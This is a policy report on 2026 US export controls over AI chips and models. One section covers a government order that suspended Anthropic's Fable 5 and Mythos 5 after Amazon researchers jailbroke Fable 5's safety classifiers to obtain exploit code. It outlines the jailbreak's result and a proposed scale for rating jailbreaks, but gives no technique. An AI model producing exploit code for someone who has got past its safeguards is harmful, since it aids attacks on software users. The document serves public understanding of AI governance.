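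Collecting the charge as an import duty is safer legally, because the Constitution allows such duties. A challenger could still argue that the charge is really an export tax if it applies only because the chips are going abroad. Such a case may never reach court, because Nvidia has the clearest reason to sue but wanted the sales.

The security objection remains even if the charge is lawful, because the government earns money only when officials approve a licence. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three anonymous sources who say Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, but their accounts do not show that revenue was the motive.

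### What reached China

Chinese companies repeatedly bought fewer chips than the announcements had suggested. In March 2026, after reports that Beijing had approved imports, Huang said that Nvidia had orders from several Chinese companies and was restarting H200 production. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips. None had received any, and the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

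AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". In August, Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s but could use them only in Hong Kong, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026). BGR also reports that the US limits each company to 100,000 chips. The limit for one company is higher than the basic allocation of about 50,000 H100 equivalents that the diffusion rule would have given a whole country such as India for three years.

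In November, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let in some chips, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, but the government was still withholding approval for large imports. Unofficial prices suggest that demand remained strong. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October, roughly three times as much as a year earlier.

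Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, for the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost $18 billion. If both reports are right, Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold. The revenue fits better with the smaller deliveries to internet companies.

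Beijing had reasons to hold back from buying the chips. It wanted customers for Chinese chipmakers and feared relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Officials also reportedly worried that the H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States before delivery. That route, which allowed Washington to collect its 25 per cent, thus made the chips harder to sell. The Congressional Research Service adds that China was pressing for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, so refusing Nvidia's finished chips may also have been a negotiating tactic.

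On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, said China had already largely refused deliveries (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). In early December there was no sign that Nvidia had resumed sales, although BIS had not withdrawn the January policy.

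### The GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH bills

Members of Congress had first tried to limit such sales with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wanted it included in the annual defence bill, the 2025 National Defense Authorization Act. Nvidia led lobbying against it, with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the bill. The January rule from BIS similarly requires exporters to certify that Chinese sales will not delay American orders, but BIS can change the rule without asking Congress.

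The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance in January 2026, would give Congress more control over chip exports. Under the original House version, the Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a sale by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This power is weak because the president can veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

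A newer version, from Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, would ban sales of Blackwell-quality chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Senate included it in its draft of the 2026 defence bill, but the House passed a draft without comparable limits. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work for the restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House suggested changes but had not endorsed the bill by mid-November.

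Eastland, citing unnamed sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add the bill to the final defence package, and that he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Both houses still had to pass the package.

The 18-month bar would not stop H200 sales, because the chip predates the Blackwell generation. It would mainly write Trump's existing limit into law and temporarily prevent him from trading it away. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), he suggested in November that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If Congress passed the bill in December and did not extend the bar, it could expire in mid-2028, before the earliest date he suggested.

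## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Until then the government had applied export controls on AI almost entirely to chips, which affect what developers can build and run, but this order applied to finished models that people were already using. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone in response, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later.

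### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, comes with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

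Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that his researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) compiles press accounts of what followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls with officials that this jailbreak was narrow. At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

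Lutnick required a licence for sending the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied to a bank in Paris, a Canadian programmer on a work visa in Ohio and some of Anthropic's own engineers, but an American could lawfully have kept using both models.

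Anthropic could not separate the two groups because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many requests come from software, with no person logging in. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a company's sales or coding tools might send requests to Fable 5 automatically. If a foreign employee used those tools, the company could have made a deemed export without noticing. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic disabled both models that night.

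Two weeks of almost daily talks led to a second letter on 26 June, in which Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

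The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon found. Anthropic says the classifier succeeds in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

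### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, the 2018 Act's section on emerging and foundational technologies, lets the department impose interim controls on technology essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. The second, § 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

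Neither provision fits the order neatly. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But § 744.22 concerns listed countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to cover every foreign person. The emerging-technology section has no such list, but it has a process of interagency review and public notice, and four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed it.

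The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule. That rule fits best when an employee has access to the model's weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", but notes that barring foreign employees from them could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Ordinary customers are a harder case, because they only send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, and never receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 BIS rule, a "release" has to reveal the technology, and potential access is not enough. Even the diffusion rule's unenforced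 control on weights did not cover this kind of use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked it.

The government could argue that a customer can extract the technology by asking a model enough questions. In distillation, a developer trains one model on a large number of another model's answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters this argument by comparing a model's answers to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. If object code is not a release despite the possibility of laborious extraction, it is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should be.

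Rozenshtein describes a narrower theory, under which some individual answers are themselves controlled technology. Working attack code, for example, might count as information necessary to use hacking tools that BIS already controls. But most answers contain no such information, so to justify banning all foreign use on this theory, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and that was in dispute.

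On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company also planned to seek an injunction. Because the department lifted the controls a week later, the court may never rule on whether access to a hosted model is an export.

### The reasons each side gave

Reporters who saw the first letter described it differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Both reports can be right, because "unacceptable risk" is the finding that § 744.22 requires, and Lutnick could make it without giving supporting facts. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence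 uses the models would serve.

Officials gave further explanations outside the letter, and these sometimes differed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, he refused, and they reluctantly issued the order. An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) agreed that the jailbreak had prompted the order, but said the model also had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

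The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Anthropic could end the danger by repairing Fable 5's safeguards if they were the weak point, but a better classifier would help much less if the weak point was the government's networks. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic changed the safeguards and made its promises, which fits Sacks's explanation somewhat better.

Semafor also reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. Semafor separately reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. None of these accounts mentions biological weapons.

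Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. On 30 June it added that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

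If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no extra help, because anyone could have got the same help from a weaker model. But Anthropic ran the tests and badly wanted its product back. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers got from the model, and a more determined user might have got more with the same jailbreak. Anthropic reports that testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, the testers' view is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's decision, since he and CAISI belong to the same department.

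The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. Senior White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Someone close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

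Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI handles such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). It remains unclear what officials thought the jailbreak could do, whether anyone in China had used it, and why they restricted only one company's models if the technique also worked on others.

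Lutnick's legal argument was about a rival state, but what prompted the order was a jailbreak that might have let anyone misuse Fable 5. The order was broader than a rival state required, since it also covered friendly governments that pose no military threat. It did not suit the jailbreak problem either, because its terms let an American extortionist go on using the jailbreak. American criminals lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not comply without shutting everyone out.

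### Criticism and defence

Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. They review licence applications, but BIS can create a new licence requirement by letter without their formal approval. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers connected with China. A quick private procedure is easier to defend for a shipment to one factory than for a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of writing rules that apply equally to everyone.

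Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind his finding and the conditions under which he would lift the order. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. A published rule sets out such standards and conditions in advance, so companies can plan around it.

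Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and without any contractual remedy. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

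The harm to cyber defence probably came mainly from losing access to Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked a good deal of legitimate security work, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Mythos 5 was better at finding flaws, and the partners who had it lost access for two weeks or more. Foreign partners waited longer than American ones because the 26 June list consisted of American institutions.

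The order may also do lasting damage to trust. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge. Chinese companies now lead in publishing such models, so an order meant to protect American security could push allies towards Chinese technology.

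Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused terms that would have let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the denial less convincing by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right about the company. However, on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Officials therefore seem to have been worried about frontier models generally, not only Anthropic's, though the government did not impose an order with penalties on OpenAI as it had on Anthropic.

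The best defence of the order is that delay could have been worse. Loveless makes the government's case as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later, because a suspension, unlike an attack, can be reversed. Secrecy is also partly justified, since describing a working jailbreak publicly would teach it to others. A Commerce Department spokesman pointed out that officials had dealt with their concerns about Mythos 5 in two weeks.

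This reasoning would justify shutting down almost any model. Anthropic says that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. Officials therefore need a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools (its "uplift"), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily other people could find the technique. If Anthropic's test results are correct, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on uplift.

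Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to do so if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to set the standards if the government intends to decide when models can be available.

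### Whether a general rule followed

In July Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. For now, he pointed to the voluntary scheme in Trump's executive order of 2 June. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that this order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, which Lutnick imposed on Anthropic ten days later.

Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers have now learned BIS can restrict a model's spread if they ignore the order's procedure. That threat makes the arrangement voluntary only in a limited sense. An unnamed official had already told Axios that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release.

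Mayer Brown suggests a more regular method. Once officials have identified the technical features that worry them, BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, its temporary category for items not yet on the main list. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence. The control would not by itself settle whether remote use counts as an export.

### Controlling access compared with controlling chips

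Chip controls work slowly and indirectly. When BIS blocks a sale, the buyer has less computing power than it wanted, and its models may later be weaker or its service smaller. Chips the buyer already owns keep working, as Nvidia's H800s did for DeepSeek. The order on Anthropic, by contrast, cut off users' access to the models within hours, whatever hardware they had. It was also easier to undo, because Anthropic could restore the service in a day, whereas a developer that goes without chips for a year cannot recover the lost training time.

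The R Street Institute is partly right to argue that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, with serial numbers to record and sites to inspect. A hosted model has a chokepoint in the developer's servers, and the company can cut off access in an evening, but it has no good way to tell which users to block. Someone can open an account with an email address and disguise their location with ordinary software, and an American can pass the answers on to a foreigner. Anthropic banned use from inside China, but this did not stop GTG-1002, the group it blamed for the 2025 espionage campaign and linked to the Chinese state.

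Under the Entity List, exporters can sell many goods to anyone BIS has not named. The approved list of 26 June did the reverse, letting Anthropic supply only the organisations Lutnick had named. Such a list suits a specialised tool for a hundred institutions with security teams. Applying one to a public service would require identity checks on every customer, which would burden many harmless people and still miss anyone using a borrowed account.

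The two measures also harm different people. A ban on chip sales to China hurts Nvidia and its Chinese customers but has little effect on a hospital in Manchester. The order on Anthropic hurt the hospital too, along with American companies that officials had no complaint against.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the weights of such models stay in the United States while their abilities cross borders, and doubts that a system for controlling things can govern abilities. In June officials could govern the model's abilities because it was on servers that an American company controlled. They had no such control over Kimi K2.7, which according to Anthropic could reproduce Amazon's demonstration. The following month Kimi K3, the Chinese model that had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks, became available for anyone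 to download, and Lutnick could not withdraw it by letter. Chip controls cannot withdraw a published model either, but they can make a model slower or more expensive to train before it is published.

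## Chip smuggling, rented computing and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips can buy them from smugglers, who obtain them in another country and send them on to China. It can also rent time on chips in a foreign data centre, send its data there over the internet and download the finished model. Smuggling has been illegal since the controls began, but BIS told companies for years that renting out computing power was outside its rules. BIS changed its position in November 2026, during a scandal over a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting other chips to China.

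### How many chips smugglers bring in

A chip may pass through several companies before anyone uses it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy directly from Nvidia or server builders, while others buy from small resellers around the world, which get their stock from a few large distributors. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller means to divert the chips. BIS counts ignoring obvious warning signs as knowledge, but even an honest seller can lose track of its chips after the second or third resale.

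Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimates have wide ranges. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used press investigations and other public evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times, using sales contracts and company filings, reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, that is roughly 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year at the same pace. The two estimates are broadly consistent, but both are based on smuggling that somebody noticed.

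At the low end of the CNAS range, 10,000 smuggled chips would need almost ten months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, while the 140,000 at the high end would need about three weeks. These estimates assume that the chips are H100s doing useful work 40 per cent of the time and that one developer has them all in one place. Smuggled chips probably arrive in batches for many buyers, so they add less to frontier training than the same number held by one developer would, although scattered chips can still run finished models.

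The court cases account for only a small part of these totals. On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. On the day of the announcement, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China.

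In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors accused three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, of conspiring to send chips to China, but they have yet to prove the charges. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to deceive inspectors into thinking that machines already in China were still in place. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection.

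### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law.

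The US investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement from the Justice and Commerce departments that Business Standard's *Explained* summarises. In May 2025, Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put it on an internal "no-sell" list. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

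The department's reasons for waiting are disputed. TechCrunch reported before the listing that the government had wanted to blacklist the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Other press reports accused the department of deliberately ignoring smuggling. Democrats in Congress have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the department's investigation, according to SGGP's *Mỹ đưa Megaspeed vào danh sách đen*, a Vietnamese report. The department acted only after the case had become a public scandal. It might have held back to avoid warning a suspect, but that would not explain this timing.

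The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who founded Megaspeed. According to HeadTopics' *Jensen Huang built the company that powers AI*, the Times also reported that US officials had concluded she was a Chinese spy, recruited to get Nvidia to make its most advanced chips more available in China. She left Megaspeed in August 2025 and is reportedly in China.

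Jensen Huang admitted the relationship, and Nvidia's board began an investigation. According to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*, the board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of another relationship, this one with an executive who reported to him. The board reinstated him 11 days later, hours before the Commerce Department announced Megaspeed's listing. His resignation is weak evidence about smuggling because the reports just before it concerned his conduct at work, not where any chips had gone.

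The listing does not establish that Megaspeed broke the law either. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes BIS as citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. A company can present that risk without having diverted anything. The week before the listing, the Justice and Commerce departments had promised to use their full legal powers if they found violations, which suggests that they were still investigating. Megaspeed has promised to cooperate.

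Megaspeed has reportedly bought more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. The number of chips is close to the CNAS median for all chips smuggled into China in 2024, but it counts every chip Megaspeed bought. A company that rents out computing power needs many chips, and any still in Malaysia have not been smuggled into China.

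Critics also doubt that the listing will have much effect. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to many foreign-made goods. Since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, he argued that the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will now deny Megaspeed's licence applications by default. The omission therefore matters mainly for weaker foreign-made chips that fall outside that rule.

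### Checking where the chips are

Officials could settle part of the Megaspeed question by finding out where its chips are. BIS can send inspectors, but Avellar and Grunewald say the agency has outdated technology and a small budget. The administration has requested $450 million for it for 2027, which they think would still leave it short of what it needs. They therefore favour checks that exporters or independent auditors could carry out alongside BIS.

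Paperwork takes little effort to check, but it is also easy to forge. Auditors could inspect a data centre by live video, though an operator might stage the scene or generate it with AI. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking a customer to send back a randomly chosen chip at short notice. A customer who had already shipped that chip to China would struggle to return it.

Their most automated proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

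greatest possible distance = ½ × signal speed × response time

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within about 200 kilometres, which fits a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so the chip cannot appear nearer than it is.

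The method would fail if a smuggler extracted the secret key and installed it in a machine near the server. It also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be running to respond. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the checks need trusted servers fairly close to the data centres. Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate the method as highly effective and think it could be ready in about a year, since it relies on security features that chips already have.

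The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips. SIA, the American chip industry's trade association, opposed the bill in March 2026 because it would impose "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms and might reduce foreign customers' trust in American chips (SIA 2026). The feasibility objection looks weak, since Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install.

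The concern that foreign buyers will distrust the chips is better founded. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. A system that only checks a chip's location cannot shut it down, but a foreign buyer may not believe that Washington would stop at location checks.

Even perfect location checks could not show who is using a chip. If Megaspeed keeps 10,000 chips in Johor and rents them all to a company in Beijing, every chip will pass the check.

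### Renting before November 2026

BIS had restricted chip purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since 2023. The end of the diffusion rule left some doubt about whether this restriction still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy an H100, but it could rent thousands of them from a nearby data centre without one.

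BIS had explained that renting was different because a company that sells computing time is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this from the agency's old guidance. The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations.

This legal distinction makes little practical difference to a developer who wants to train a model. The developer can upload its data, train on the rented chips and copy the finished weights back to China. Renting became even more useful in 2026, because Beijing was holding back most of the H200s that Washington had approved, and Chinese companies could use better chips abroad than either government would let them have in China.

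There was a reasonable case for letting Chinese customers rent computing power. A data-centre owner can cut off a customer, but the US government cannot recover a chip from a laboratory in Shanghai. The owner can also record how much computing power each customer uses, and has a reason to obey American rules because it needs new American chips. But these advantages matter only if somebody checks the records and is willing to act on them.

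### What the new rule controls

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS considers comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the controls still apply to the same classes of advanced chips and servers.

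The main addition is § 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP to or for companies from China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places.

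An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

which press reports round to 750. It takes only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s to reach the same figure. With 760 H100s doing useful work 40 per cent of the time, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. DeepSeek's V3, which needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would take almost four months. The threshold thus prevents a Chinese developer from renting enough for frontier training at one site without a licence, but leaves room for a good deal of smaller work.

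A data-centre company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites connected to work as a single pool. A Chinese customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. The 7,000 chips would be of little use for one large training run, which needs fast links between chips, but they could be used to answer questions from many users.

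It is less clear how BIS will count several Chinese customers at one site. Some law firms describe the limit as applying to "a company" and others to "companies". If each customer has its own allowance, ten customers could rent 700 H100s each from one data centre without triggering the rule. If BIS adds them together, the same ten would exceed the limit by renting 80 each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies consider commenting on how BIS adds up computing power.

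### Who has to check the customers

BIS expects exporters to find out who rents a foreign data centre's chips and who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The presumption removes an exporter's incentive to avoid asking questions, a familiar weakness of controls that depend on knowledge.

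According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the checks also cover a customer outside the listed countries if it trains models for, or provides them to, a company in one of those countries. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the checks by hiring a Singapore company to train its models. Read broadly, the provision could also affect a European developer that rents chips in Norway and sells access to its model to a business in Shanghai.

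The controls also apply after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the change of use requires permission from BIS. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn recipients of this. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

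BIS will review applications case by case, whereas it still presumes denial for direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese company that would probably be refused if it tried to buy 5,000 B200s might therefore get permission to use the same number in Malaysia. BIS has not explained what would persuade it to grant a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists this among the questions the rule leaves open, along with what will happen to data centres that apply within the 90 days but get no licence.

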